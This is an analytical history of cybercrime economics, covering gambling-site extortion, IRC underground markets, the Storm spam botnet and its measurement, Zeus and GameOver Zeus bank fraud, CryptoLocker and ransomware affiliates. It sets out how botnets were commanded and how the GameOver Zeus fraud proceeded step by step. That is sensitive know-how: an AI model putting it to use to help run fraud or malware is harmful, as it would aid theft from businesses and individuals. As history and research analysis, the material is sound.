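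About two years later, BetCRIS ignored a new demand, and its site crashed the next day. According to a press story that the Computer Crime Research Center reproduced, extortionists had by then gone from using a few machines to commanding hundreds of thousands, many of them home computers on fast connections.

In 2003 and 2004 a Russian gang routinely extorted gambling sites by attacking a site briefly as a demonstration, then threatening a far larger attack unless the owner paid, according to Virus Bulletin's *Eight years for Russian DoS blackmailers* (2006). The bookmaker Canbet refused to pay £5,000, and its site went down during the Breeders' Cup horse races, according to Help Net Security's *Russian internet blackmailers jailed for extorting gambling websites*. Netcraft's *UK betting sites hit by simultaneous outages* reported other attacks at the start of the Euro 2004 football tournament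 and during Wimbledon.

Police arrested three suspects in Russia in July 2004. According to The Register's *Russian extortion gang faces 15 years* (2004), Russian officials said that the gang had attacked nine bookmakers, demanding up to $50,000 from each, and that two had paid $40,000. The officials described its members as well-educated people of 20 or 21 who had met online. In October 2006 a Russian court sentenced three men to eight years each. The Register's *Russian gambling hackers jailed* (2006) reported that prosecutors by then counted 54 attacks in 30 countries, and that the estimate of what the gang had extorted in Britain had grown to as much as $4 million.

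These figures are hard to reconcile. Officials tied only $80,000 to particular payments, while the head of the Russian cybercrime unit put the bookmakers' lost business at £40 million. He was announcing his own unit's success and may have overstated the loss. Even if the gang took the full $4 million, or a little over £2 million, his figure would mean that the bookmakers lost nearly twenty times as much as the gang gained. Extortionists, like later ransomware makers, have a reason to leave victims able to pay, but not to limit the damage further.

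### The market on IRC

The Russian gang set up its own botnets. People who could not do that, or who had stolen something they could not use, looked for partners in public chat channels. For *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Internet Miscreants* (2007), Franklin, Paxson and colleagues logged the public messages in one such market, a channel that existed on several IRC networks, for seven months in 2006. They collected more than 13 million messages from over 100,000 nicknames, labelled 3,789 randomly chosen lines by hand and trained software to classify the rest.

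Offers outnumbered requests by more than two to one. Logins for bank accounts were the most common goods on offer, and hacked computers came fifth. Offers of whole botnets were rare, ranking 38th among 48 types of advertisement. The channel also had specialists, such as the "cashier", who turned access to someone's account into money, and the "confirmer", who posed as the cardholder when a money-transfer company checked a payment.

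Franklin and colleagues sampled asking prices for hacked computers and put the cost of 1,000 at $20,000 in February 2006. For January they give $100,000 in one sentence and $10,000 in another. Their price chart stops at $35 a machine, so the $100,000 figure is probably a mistake. Even the lowest figure, $10 a machine, is 250 times Ancheta's four cents. The gap may be partly because the channel's sellers offered servers with full administrator access as well as ordinary PCs, while Ancheta sold in bulk. Sellers may also have asked for more than buyers paid.

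Franklin and colleagues also estimated how much the participants could steal. They multiplied the 87,143 card numbers that passed a basic validity check by $427.50, the median loss in reported card fraud, to get about $37 million. Adding the balances of the bank accounts that people had posted brought the total to $93 million. This assumes that every card worked and that thieves emptied every account, and the researchers accept that it is probably too high for the data they saw. They add that sellers may have held back many more cards. But the total also includes $15.9 million in mortgage balances, which are normally debts, not money a thief could withdraw.

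### Whether anyone was really buying

The market was full of cheats, whom users called rippers. Administrators marked trusted sellers as approved, but were apparently cheating too. They ran an automated service that was supposed to look up a card's credit limit. Franklin and colleagues read the source code of one such service and found that it returned made-up limits. Users had entered 25,696 different card numbers, about a quarter of all those in the logs, and had probably handed them to the administrators.

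In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Herley and Florêncio argue that such a market can hardly work. They start from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Suppose quality *q* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a seller will accept any price above *q*, and a buyer would pay up to 1.5*q*. At a price *p*, only goods of quality up to *p* are for sale, so their average quality is *p*/2. Buyers will then pay at most 1.5 × *p*/2, or three-quarters of *p*. This is always below *p*, so nobody trades, even though buyers would value every item more than its seller does.

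Rippers make this worse, and Herley and Florêncio treat them as a tax. In their example, banks block 90% of fraud, so a card that might have yielded $350 is worth $35 to a thief. It sells for $3.50, and the buyer wants to double his money. If *r* is the share of cards that come from rippers, then 35(1 − *r*) = 7, and *r* is 80%. The result depends heavily on how much fraud banks block. If they block 95%, *r* falls to 60%, and at 98% it falls to zero. Cheating could therefore explain the low prices, but the example doesn't show that it does.

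Their objection to the estimates is stronger, because none of the studies they reviewed had documented a completed sale, and an advertisement doesn't prove that one took place. They think serious criminals avoid the tax by dealing repeatedly with partners they trust, which leaves the public channels to beginners and the people who cheat them.

Franklin and colleagues had acknowledged that they could see only public messages and that most details of deals were in private ones, so the lack of observed sales is weak evidence that there were none. The Ancheta case is better evidence of whether bots were sold, because he admitted to more than 30 sales and undercover agents bought from him. Bots may also be easier to sell honestly than card numbers, because a buyer can watch a test attack take down a website but cannot tell whether a thief has sold the same card to other people. SoBe said that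 most people in the bot trade lied about the size of their networks, and that Ancheta stood out because his screenshots showed a channel with 60,000 users.

Yet the case also supports much of what Herley and Florêncio say. Ancheta delivered what he sold, but he made about $3,000 from strangers and far more once he had a regular partner and companies that paid by cheque. The Russian gang had its own botnets and members, so it didn't need the public market either. The logs are good evidence of what people wanted to sell, but not of how much money changed hands.

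### Who committed the crime

The trade let customers have a website attacked whether or not they had the skill to do it themselves. In a case from 2003, an American businessman allegedly hired a botnet operator through a middleman to knock his competitors' websites offline. The operator had developed his botnet with the author of Agobot, according to court documents summarised by the U.S. Department of Justice. One competitor lost over $200,000 in nearly two weeks of disruption. Baseline's *Jeanson James Ancheta, a.k.a. "Resili3nt"* reports from the indictment that the attacks also disrupted Amazon and the Department of Homeland Security, which were not the businessman's competitors.

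Goodman's account of the market suggests that renting gave many more people access to botnets. Renting also divided the three kinds of care between seller and customer. The seller had reason to care whether the infected machines survived, but a customer who rented them for an afternoon did not. The customer chose the victim, and Ancheta was willing to serve whoever paid. Even the least careful customer could therefore choose whom to harm, using as much force as a more skilled seller made available.

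## Storm: what a quiet spam network earned

Ancheta made about $3,000 in total from renting out bots. The Storm botnet, which appeared around the start of 2007, probably took in more than twice that every day from a single campaign advertising an online pharmacy. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) reached that estimate in *Spamalytics* by infiltrating the network and diverting some of its spam to their own websites. They believed theirs was the first large-scale measurement of how often spam leads to a sale.

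### Infection by deception

The Storm Worm, as newspapers called it, spread only by email, according to Holz, Steiner and colleagues (2008) in *Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets*. Sasser, by contrast, had broken into computers over the network. The earliest Storm message they knew of arrived on 29 December 2006, wished the reader a happy new year and carried the program as an attachment. The name came from January emails that mentioned a storm then hitting Europe. Other messages posed as greeting cards or used Labor Day and the start of the American football season as bait, and many linked to a website. If a visitor's browser looked vulnerable, the site sent it three to six different attacks, any of which could install Storm. Otherwise the operators had to persuade the visitor to install it.

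Bagle mailed itself to the addresses it found on a PC, but *Spamcraft*, by Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues, describes how Storm's bots sent the addresses they found back to the operators. By 2008 the bots mailed invitations to download Storm only when they received a message template and a list of targets. One such campaign, with an April Fool theme, ran from 31 March to 2 April 2008. The operators could therefore start and stop recruitment, which the author of a self-copying worm generally cannot do.

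### Peer-to-peer command

Storm's bots found their orders through Overnet, a file-sharing network with no central index, whose directory was split among its participants. Every bot set its clock by public time servers and combined the date with a random number from 0 to 31 to produce a search term. Other bots, acting as go-betweens, worked out the same terms and posted their own internet addresses under them. The searching bot connected to one of these addresses and asked for work. Because the terms changed daily, defenders lacked the short list of addresses to block that they'd had with Sobig.F.

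Brandon Enright, a security researcher at the University of California, San Diego, called Storm "one of the most resilient bots ever" for this reason (McCloskey, 2007, *Storm Botnet Ebbing, Says UC San Diego Analyst*). The criminals behind GameOver Zeus later used peer-to-peer command for bank fraud.

Only the search for orders was decentralised, though, and the orders came from a few master servers. The operators probably managed these themselves, at hosting companies that tolerated this kind of business. When Storm infected a PC, it tested whether outside computers could connect to it. If they could, the PC could serve as a proxy bot, relaying requests and orders. If not, it became a worker and sent spam. Kreibich and colleagues also found a layer of web proxies between the proxy bots and the operators. Someone who captured a worker could trace its orders directly only to another victim's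 PC.

Each time a worker requested a job, it received a template, word lists for varying the text to evade filters, and about 1,000 addresses. It then reported which deliveries had succeeded. The software assigned the roles, and workers switched to another proxy when theirs failed, without human help. People still wrote the messages and chose the recipients.

Unlike Sobig's updates, entries under Storm's search terms needed no digital signature, so anyone could post them. When Holz and colleagues flooded one term with false entries, the real ones almost vanished from ordinary searches within minutes and returned when the flooding stopped. A slower search that queried every machine on the network still found them, so the operators might have been able to work around a sustained attack.

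### Why the size estimates ranged so widely

Estimates of Storm's size in September 2007 ran from one million to 50 million computers, according to eWeek. Joe Stewart of the security company SecureWorks put it at between 250,000 and one million. He suspected that others had counted everyone on Overnet, including people who were only sharing files. He also pointed to Microsoft's free removal tool, which cleans infected Windows PCs every month. According to Microsoft's *New stats from our anti-malware team on Storm, other malware*, the September edition removed Storm from 274,372 of the 2,574,586 machines it cleaned. Stewart argued that a network of 50 million would have produced a far higher number. Enright (2007) wrote in *fyi*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, that Storm was "nowhere near 50 million nodes and never was". After hearing of Enright's talk that month, Levine (2007)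 reported a figure in the hundreds of thousands in *How big is the Storm botnet?*

*The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem*, by Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Spamalytics, found that estimates of Storm's size depended heavily on the counting method. Counting the identifiers used on the network over a typical day gave more than 900,000 bots, and counting internet addresses gave more than 300,000, but the real number was probably below 40,000. Because of a flaw in its code, Storm could generate only 32,767 different identifiers, so at least 96% of those 900,000 belonged to something else, such as other researchers' probes or fake entries from people trying to disrupt the network. Counting addresses also inflates the total because many home connections change address from time to time.

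The count also depends on the period it covers, since people switch their PCs on and off. Holz and colleagues found between 5,000 and 40,000 bots online at any one moment from December 2007 to early February 2008. The security company Damballa counted 230,000 active over 24 hours, according to Dark Reading's *What makes three of today's largest botnets tick, what they're after*. The largest measured total was 1,777,886, which Holz and colleagues reached by counting every address on Overnet, including file-sharers, for the whole of October 2007. A count like that could explain an estimate of one or two million. Storm was also shrinking by then, according to Enright, so the earlier estimates may have been less inflated than they look. Even so, none of these methods gives a total close to 50 million.

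### Redirecting the spam

Storm's proxies relayed orders from the master servers to the workers, so anyone who ran a proxy could alter the orders. In March 2008 Kanich and colleagues infected eight virtual machines with Storm and left them reachable from the internet so that they would become proxies. A gateway stopped the machines from doing anything harmful, such as joining a denial-of-service attack. When a master server sent the list of links to put in the spam, the researchers' software replaced them with links to the researchers' own sites before passing the list on.

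One of these sites was a near copy of the pharmacy that Storm advertised. It had a working shopping cart but returned an error when a visitor clicked "Checkout", so it never collected a name or card number. The researchers counted each visitor who got that far as a sale. Another imitated the fake postcard page that spread Storm, but offered a harmless program that sent the researchers a short signal when run.

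Automated scanners run by security companies and other research groups also visited the sites, so the researchers excluded visitors that behaved like scanners, for example by loading none of a page's images. On the pharmacy site, the excluded visitors accounted for about 10% of IP addresses but 87% of non-image requests.

Storm's operators ordered the spam, and the researchers changed only where its links led. They argued that the workers would otherwise have sent it through another proxy, to the same people, with links to a dangerous site. Virus Bulletin's *Riders on a Storm* (2008) wrongly reported that the researchers had instructed the botnet to send the spam, and said that security experts might question the ethics.

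| | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 | 40,135,487 |
| Accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the site, without scanners | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Sales, or people who ran the program | 28 | 316 | 225 |

About one pharmacy message in 33,000 brought a visitor to the site, and one visitor in 376 tried to buy something, or one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million messages. Messages that tricked people into running the program that joined their computers to the botnet succeeded much more often. One postcard message in 265,000 and one April Fool message in 178,000 worked.

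### From 28 sales to $7,000 a day

The 28 orders totaled $2,731.88, and all but one were for male-enhancement products. That is a little over $100 a day for the 26 days of measurement, or about $140 a day for the 19 days when the campaign was active. Kanich and colleagues estimated that their proxies handled about 1.5% of Storm's workers. Dividing by 0.015 gives roughly $7,000 a day for the whole campaign, or $9,500 on active days. If the spam had never paused, it would have brought in about $3.5 million a year. Joshua Corman of IBM had said that Storm's spam was making "millions and millions of dollars every day", which is hundreds of times the daily estimate.

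The researchers described these extrapolations as speculation and warned others not to apply their conversion rates elsewhere. The estimate is based on only 28 orders. If orders arrive independently, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 40, which would put the daily total between roughly $4,600 and $10,000. The 1.5% figure matters just as much, because the total would halve if the proxies had really handled 3% of the workers. The total may be too high because the researchers could not tell whether the buyers would have completed their payments, or too low because they could not count repeat orders.

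The estimate also covers only one campaign. Kreibich and colleagues counted 94 types of campaign in nearly a year, including stock scams, phishing emails and job adverts that recruited people to pass on money or goods for criminals. The pharmacy experiment didn't measure what those earned, so Corman's figure could be closer to the truth for Storm as a whole than for its pharmacy spam. For the figure to be right, though, the other campaigns would have to have been vastly more profitable.

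### Who was selling the pills

The retail price of sending spam was just under $80 per million messages, according to anecdotal reports that Kanich and colleagues cite. At that price, sending the 347.6 million messages would have cost more than $25,000, but they produced only $2,732 in sales. The sender would probably have kept only about half of that, since online pharmacies typically paid advertisers a commission of 40–50%. That is about $4 per million messages, a twentieth of the price of sending them. Yet the spam continued, and the researchers suggested that Storm's operators were running the pharmacy campaign themselves and so paid nobody to deliver it.

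The price alone is weak evidence because it is what a spammer paid for delivery, and someone who rented the bots and sent the messages himself might have paid much less. At Ancheta's 2004 price of four cents each, the 31,348 workers involved would have cost about $1,250, close to half of the sales. An operator with idle bots also loses little by renting them cheaply to a favoured customer. Goldman (2009), in *Spam Not So Profitable?*, reported that pharmacy spammers had to own the botnet to make money, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a claim.

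The target lists are better evidence that Storm's operators promoted the pharmacy themselves. The operators must have run the campaigns that recruited new bots, and these used almost exactly the same mix of email domains as the pharmacy spam. Addresses that Storm had copied from infected PCs also turned up in both. Kanich and colleagues found neither pattern in the smaller campaigns, which may have been the work of paying customers. This fits the rumours Schneier repeated in *The Storm Worm* (2007) that the operators were leasing out the botnet and dividing it up, presumably to sell. It also fits Kreibich and colleagues' finding that the job adverts relied on fixed web addresses, which filters could easily block, while the pharmacy campaign was much more sophisticated. But the operators could have shared their lists with a close partner, so the pharmacy's promoters may not have been exactly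 the same people.

If the operators did own the campaign, their main cost was their own labour. Kanich and colleagues guessed that this was about the pay of two or three good programmers, compared with about $1.75 million a year in commission. Press reports later named Peter Levashov, a Russian spammer, as the man behind Storm. He pleaded guilty in an American court in 2018 to charges over a different botnet, Kelihos.

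### How quiet Storm was

Owners of infected computers had little chance of noticing Storm because it hid with a rootkit, software that conceals other programs from users and security tools. Its spam was still hard for mail providers to miss. During one period, Storm sent more than 10% of the spam that reached decoy addresses monitored by Holz and colleagues. Its bots also took part in denial-of-service attacks.

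Spamming also exposed individual machines. Kanich and colleagues checked 40,864 worker bots against a blacklist of computers that had sent spam, and 81% appeared on it. Most of those were listed before the researchers saw them receive orders. For the rest, the median delay was an hour and a half. A blacklisted PC stayed in the botnet, but many mail servers refused its messages, so it was worth less to the operators.

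Microsoft added Storm to its removal tool because the malware was so common, and ITBusiness.ca reported that the tool eventually cleaned half a million PCs. "They realized they were in our gun sights," said Jimmy Kuo of Microsoft, explaining why the operators gave up. At the time, though, Kuo had expected the botnet to recover slowly as the same people infected their computers again. It did recover for a while, growing sharply over Christmas 2007. Microsoft also conceded that it had probably only driven the operators to another botnet. By mid-2008 Storm had dwindled, and on 21 September its hosted servers went offline and it fell silent, according to Kreibich and colleagues. Its peer-to-peer network had no central server to seize, but it could not work without the few servers that issued its orders.

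### Why profit favours quiet

A simple calculation shows why an operator who lives off a botnet should try to avoid attention. Suppose that an infected machine earns *r* dollars a day, and that each day there is a chance *h* of losing it, because the owner cleans or replaces it. The chance that the operator still has it after *k* days is (1 − *h*)^*k*. Adding up the expected income from each day gives the machine's value:

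*r* + *r*(1 − *h*) + *r*(1 − *h*)^2 + … = *r*/*h*

An infected machine that earns two cents a day and has a 1% daily chance of being lost will last 100 days and earn $2, on average. If the operator works it hard enough to earn 20 cents a day but raises the daily chance of loss to 20%, it will last five days and earn $1, on average. Noisier activity increases a machine's total earnings only if it raises daily income by a larger factor than it raises the risk of loss.

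The two cents and the 1% are illustrative, but Storm's figures give values of a similar size. A network that stays the same size loses as many machines each day as it recruits, so *r*/*h* is its total daily income divided by its daily recruits. The calculation therefore doesn't depend on Storm's disputed size. Kanich and colleagues estimated that Storm's recruiting campaigns could add between 3,500 and 8,500 bots a day. Dividing $7,000 by those numbers gives about 80 cents to $2 per machine, before the pharmacy takes its share. The true value may have been lower because Storm was shrinking, or higher because it did not recruit every day and had other income.

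Over the first five days, the overworked machine earns about 67 cents and the quiet one about 10, and the quiet machine doesn't catch up until about day 69. Someone who wants attention gets it in those first days, while computers are failing and reporters are calling, and loses nothing when the owners clean up afterwards. An operator who expects the police or a hosting company to shut down the whole network soon also has reason to overwork machines. With these figures, a daily chance of shutdown of just over 1% is enough to make that the better choice. Keeping quiet is therefore more profitable mainly for operators who expect to stay in business for months.

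The calculation assumes that *r* and *h* stay constant, that new machines cost nothing and that money is worth as much in three months as today. It also assumes that working a machine harder makes the operator more likely to lose it. Storm's spammers show that this need not be true, because a PC could send enough spam to be blacklisted within hours without its owner noticing.

Under this formula, a botnet's operator has a reason to take care of infected machines but not to spare third parties, whose costs of sorting, filtering and deleting spam appear in neither *r* nor *h*. If the 1.5% estimate is right, Storm's pharmacy campaign sent about 23 billion messages in those 26 days to make about 1,900 sales.

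## Zeus, GameOver Zeus and ransomware: fraud and extortion by organised groups

Storm's pharmacy spam brought in money about $100 at a time. Zeus, a program in use by 2007, let criminals steal directly from bank accounts, and one theft could bring in millions. Some of the people behind it later moved into ransomware, which locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key.

### The Zeus kit

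Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian known online as Slavik, created Zeus in 2005 or 2006, according to *GameOver ZeuS* (Sandee, 2015), a history by a researcher at the Dutch security company Fox-IT. American prosecutors charged Bogachev in 2014, but he has never stood trial. For several years he sold Zeus as a kit. *Business Model of a Botnet* (Putman, Abhishta and Nieuwenhuis, 2018) puts the price at between $700 and just under $10,000. Hundreds of people used it, many with pirated copies, and in 2011 its source code became public.

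Zeus recorded what people typed, but its main strength was the "webinject", a rule for changing a particular web page on the infected PC. Encrypting the connection to the bank didn't prevent this, because Zeus altered the page inside the victim's browser before the browser displayed it. For example, a login page might include an added box asking for a one-time code, and the victim had little reason to doubt it.

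By 2009 at the latest, Bogachev was working closely with a group that researchers called the Jabber Zeus crew. Its members got new features early and requested others that suited their thefts. In late 2010 he announced that he was giving up Zeus and that the author of a rival kit would look after his customers, but the crew continued to receive private versions.

### Thieves and money mules

The Justice Department's *Nine Charged in Conspiracy to Steal Millions of Dollars Using “Zeus” Malware* summarises an August 2012 indictment that describes the alleged roles of the crew's members. Vyacheslav Penchukov, a Ukrainian, allegedly coordinated the stolen logins and the money mules, people who let stolen money pass through their bank accounts. He and a systems administrator received an alert whenever the malware captured a new account. Another man managed the group's funds, a coder developed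 new ways to break into banking systems, and two Ukrainians handled a network of mules in Britain. Mules in the United States withdrew the money and wired it abroad.

By October 2010, according to the FBI, a gang using Zeus had stolen $70 million from hundreds of small and medium-sized American businesses in 18 months, out of $220 million it had tried to take. Krebs on Security's *Ukraine Detains 5 Individuals Tied to $70 Million in eBanking Heists* (2010) reported that Ukrainian authorities had detained five suspected leaders of the gang, which had ordered specialised versions of Zeus from the malware's developer.

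The thieves' main constraint was probably the supply of mules. Route Fifty's *CyberEye* (2011) explained that each transfer had to stay under $10,000 to avoid American reporting rules, and that a mule could typically make only one or two. Moving $70 million this way would take at least 7,000 successful transfers and, at two each, 3,500 mules. Prosecutors initially charged 92 people. A gang short of mules gains little from infecting another hundred thousand PCs, because it can't move the extra money. It gains more from choosing the accounts most worth robbing.

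### GameOver Zeus and robbery by hand

In September 2011 the crew moved its bots to a new version, which researchers named GameOver Zeus after a file on its command server. Like Storm, it was a peer-to-peer network, but it accepted updates only from someone with a private cryptographic key, and Bogachev issued them. *Gameover Zeus* (Sandee, Werner and Peterson, 2015), a set of conference slides, lists daily changes to the settings and weekly new versions of the program.

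The group called itself the "business club". Sandee counts more than 50 people in it, including fraudsters, mule recruiters, technical support and outside suppliers, with Bogachev and one other person in charge. New members typically paid a fee and shared their profits. The network contained up to 27 separate botnets, each managed by a different person or team, although some were for testing or hardly used. To infect PCs, the club had preferred suppliers of spam and of exploit kits, programs that attack the browsers of people visiting a website.

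The club's most-used method of bank fraud worked like this:

1. The victim, often someone in a company's accounts department, logged in to the bank and typed a one-time code into the extra box. The page then showed a "Please wait" message.
2. The login details appeared on a control panel in front of one of the fraudsters, who logged in to the real bank. He could route his connection through the victim's own PC, so that the bank saw a familiar address.
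3. If the account held enough money, he chose a mule account and set up a transfer.
4. When the bank asked for another code, he pressed a button that put the question to the victim. If a second employee had to approve the payment, a message told the victim to call that colleague over to "unlock" the account.
5. The victim then saw an error message with advice to try again later. For large thefts the club sometimes launched a denial-of-service attack on the bank's website, so that nobody could log in and the bank's staff were too busy to notice the transfer.

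Individual thefts ranged from $10,000 to $6.9 million, according to Sandee and his co-speakers. Mules with personal accounts could not receive such sums, so the club also used company accounts. Many belonged to supposed trading or shipping firms in two Chinese towns near the Russian border, which were unusual places for American businesses to buy goods. Setting up these accounts was expensive, and the club had to keep them off bank blacklists until it used them.

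The Justice Department's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* estimates that the botnet infected between 500,000 and one million computers, about a quarter of them in the United States, and caused more than $100 million in losses. Sandee gives an average of 200,000 infections active at any one time. The figures may not conflict, since the total number of infected machines can far exceed the number online, as it did with Storm. Sandee thinks the true losses were higher than the official estimate, because the group robbed people in many countries and no single investigation added up the losses.

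To avoid being caught, the club hid its servers behind layers of proxies and did not let members write attacks against banks in Russia. Someone also used a few of the botnets to search PCs in Georgia, Turkey and Ukraine for secret government documents. Sandee speculates that Bogachev was working for the Russian state and received protection in return, which might explain why nobody has arrested him.

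### CryptoLocker

From September 2013, members of the club also installed CryptoLocker on some of their bots. It encrypted the victim's files and demanded payment, usually $300 or two bitcoins, for the key. Other copies arrived by email, disguised as voicemails or delivery notices. According to the Justice Department, CryptoLocker had infected more than 234,000 computers by April 2014.

Bank fraud was possible on only a small share of infected PCs, so for most bots the alternative to ransom was something like spam. Almost every PC holds files that someone wants back, and CryptoLocker, like Gpcode in 2004, made money by encrypting them. It also needed no mules, since the victim sent the money. If 1.3% of victims paid $300, a locked PC brought in an average of $3.90. That is more than the 80 cents to $2 that a Storm bot might have earned over its time in the botnet, though the two figures are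 five years apart.

The 1.3% comes from Fox-IT's *CryptoLocker ransomware intelligence report* (2014), which put total takings at about $3 million over nine months. The Justice Department's announcement cited "one estimate" of more than $27 million in the first two months. At $700 a victim, near the top of the usual range, $27 million would require about 38,600 payers, or 16% of all the computers infected by the following April. At $300 it would require 38%. Infosecurity Magazine's *CryptoLocker's Ransom Haul Potentially Close to $1 Million in 100 Days* reports that researchers at Dell SecureWorks found payments of 1,216 bitcoins in the first 100 days, worth about $380,000 if the criminals had sold them on arrival. That count probably missed some payments, but the $27 million estimate is about 70 times larger.

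Fox-IT's figures don't fit the infection count perfectly either. It would take about 4,300 to 10,000 people paying $300 to $700 each to reach $3 million, and if 1.3% of victims paid, there were at least 330,000 victims. Fox-IT may have counted more infections than the Justice Department, or some victims may have paid more. A total of a few million dollars is still far more plausible than $27 million.

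Most CryptoLocker victims paid nothing, and Fox-IT thought many of them had lost their files for good. Sandee concluded that CryptoLocker often did far more damage than the bank fraud.

### How the 2014 takedown worked

Microsoft took legal action against GameOver Zeus in 2012. Sandee says the action did the botnet no harm and led many of the criminals to change their online identities, which set researchers back. At the end of May 2014, police forces and companies from more than ten countries tried again, using court orders and a technical attack on each of the botnet's three means of communication.

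Every bot kept a list of neighbours from which it got updates. Researchers replaced the entries with the addresses of machines they controlled, much as others had flooded Storm with false entries. This stopped the operators from sending out a repaired version, but bots could still pass stolen data through infected PCs that served as proxies. Each bot kept a list of up to 20 of these proxies and switched to another only when the current one stopped responding, so the researchers needed internet providers to cut off the proxies that bots were using.

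As a fallback, a bot that lost contact with the others calculated a long list of web addresses and looked there for instructions. The operators needed to register only one of these addresses to regain control. The researchers worked out the formula, calculated the addresses in advance and pointed them at their own server. They needed help from the companies that run address endings such as .com and .org, some of which helped voluntarily and others only under a court order. The court also ordered American internet providers to block the fallback addresses ending in .ru, Russia's address ending.

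The Justice Department's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* summarises a later status report, in which the government said that all or nearly all active bots now contacted only the substitute server. Infections had fallen by just 31%, so most of the PCs still carried the program, but criminals no longer controlled them. Investigators also seized CryptoLocker's servers, and the program could no longer encrypt newly infected machines. In August, Fox-IT and FireEye began offering victims free decryption keys.

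The takedown ended the botnet but did not stop the people involved. Bogachev remained free, with a $3 million reward on offer, and The Record reported years later that he and another alleged member, Maksim Yakubets, were still wanted. According to the Justice Department's *Foreign National Pleads Guilty to Role in Cybercrime Schemes* (2024), Penchukov helped lead a group that spread IcedID, another program for stealing bank logins, from at least November 2018 to February 2021. IcedID also gave ransomware groups a way into infected computers. One victim was the University of Vermont Medical Center, which lost more than $30 million and could not provide many critical services for over two weeks. Swiss police arrested Penchukov in 2022, and he pleaded guilty in Nebraska in February 2024.

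### Core groups and affiliates

Most large ransomware operations now divide the work between a core group, which writes the software and usually runs the payment site, and affiliates, who break in to organisations and share the ransom. The arrangement is older than ransomware. In *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, Thomas, Huang and colleagues describe how online pharmacies recruited hundreds or thousands of independent spammers as affiliates. The pharmacies paid only for sales, so they lost nothing on affiliates who sold nothing, and affiliates could switch pharmacies at any time.

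Locky, a ransomware family that appeared in 2016, worked in a similar way. In July 2017, researchers from Google, New York University and elsewhere traced more than $25 million in ransoms over two years (Brandom, 2017, *Ransomware Victims Have Paid Out More than $25 Million, Google Study Finds*). One of the researchers said Locky succeeded because the people who maintained the software were separate from those who infected machines.

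Locky still went out in bulk by email, but over the next few years many affiliates turned to breaking into one organisation at a time. An affiliate would buy access, perhaps from a group like Penchukov's, or steal it, and spend days or weeks exploring the network. He would then copy confidential files, destroy the backups and start encrypting every machine at once, often at night or over a weekend. A company that could not operate might pay millions. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, initially estimated ransomware payments at about $814 million for 2024, down from $1.25 billion the year before.

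Police have increasingly targeted the programs that ransomware groups use to get into victims' computers. Operation Endgame, an international effort that Europol coordinates, took down servers behind IcedID and several similar programs in May 2024. Another round in May 2025 took down about 300 servers and led to arrest warrants for 20 people.

### How much the software did alone

Compared with the worms of 2003 and 2004, these groups left less to the software.

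| | What spread it | Who chose the victims | Who or what did the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sasser | The worm itself | Nobody | The worm |
| GameOver Zeus | Spam and exploit kits from suppliers | Fraudsters, after seeing the account | Fraudsters, with the victim's unwitting help |
| CryptoLocker | GameOver Zeus bots and email | Operators, mostly by country | The program |
| Recent affiliate ransomware | Affiliates, one network at a time | Affiliates | The program, when an affiliate starts it |

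Money explains much of this. Banks' systems differed, and a person could improvise when an unexpected question came up. A person could also notice that an account held enough money to justify using one of the few good mule accounts. Ransomware affiliates benefited from human judgement in a similar way, because a large company's ransom might be thousands of times what CryptoLocker charged a household.

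Criminals continued to use automation, especially when each victim was worth little, though it became less common in more lucrative attacks. Some Zeus users wrote webinjects that entered and authorised bank transfers automatically. The version before GameOver Zeus could infect other files on a PC, as an old-fashioned virus does. CryptoLocker encrypted whatever it found without instructions from an operator. Its operators often controlled only where they sent it, which was to five English-speaking countries because the ransom note was only in English. In 2017 WannaCry combined ransomware with a worm and spread without anyone choosing its victims.

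Human control also made the attacks more harmful to victims. The fraudster at the control panel used his judgement to steal more from the account, and a ransomware affiliate who spent a week in a network could find and destroy the backups that would have limited the damage.

### Gang, firm or network

Prosecutors describe these groups as gangs. The Justice Department called the people behind GameOver Zeus "a tightly knit gang", and Penchukov pleaded guilty under a racketeering law written with the Mafia in mind. But prosecutors who use that law have to show that the defendants belonged to an "enterprise", so they have a reason to stress how united the groups were.

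Jonathan Lusthaus, a sociologist who has interviewed investigators and former cybercriminals in many countries, is more sceptical about the comparison with mafias. Mafia researchers often reserve the term "organised crime" for groups that govern a market, for instance by deciding who may trade in it and charging for protection. Most cybercriminal groups don't do this, and Lusthaus describes cybercrime as an industry, with firms, freelancers and marketplaces.

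Thomas and colleagues describe a looser structure, calling the underground economy "a loose federation of specialists". Sandee, who had seen the business club's internal records, wrote that one could argue it had "no true hierarchy", only suppliers and customers. His own account gives reasons to doubt this, since the club had two leaders, membership fees and a support team, and from September 2011 every mule manager and fraudster had to work through a shared system. Only Bogachev could send updates to the whole network. The club's core looks like a small firm, and the teams running the separate botnets look more like its franchisees. Thomas and colleagues also warn that researchers mainly see criminals who trade on forums, so tightly run groups that avoid forums may be more common than the literature suggests.

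Criminal forums do some of what a mafia does. They appoint reviewers to check new sellers, and some interview applicants and ask for references or proof of past crimes. But their strongest penalty is exclusion, and an excluded criminal can look for work elsewhere.

### Whether a core group could restrain its affiliates

In May 2021 an affiliate of the ransomware group DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the east coast of the United States. The attackers got in with the password to an old remote-access account. Their software infected the company's business computers, and the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. Drivers queued for petrol in several states. Colonial paid about $4.4 million in bitcoin, more than Fox-IT estimated the whole CryptoLocker campaign had earned. American investigators later recovered most of the bitcoins.

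DarkSide already had rules for affiliates, including a ban on attacking hospitals and schools. After the attack it said it wanted to make money, not cause problems for society, and promised to check each target before its affiliates encrypted anything. Within about a week it announced it had lost access to its servers and was closing. A successor group, BlackMatter, published a list of industries that affiliates were not allowed to attack. That September its ransomware hit a farmers' cooperative in Iowa that handled grain and animal feed.

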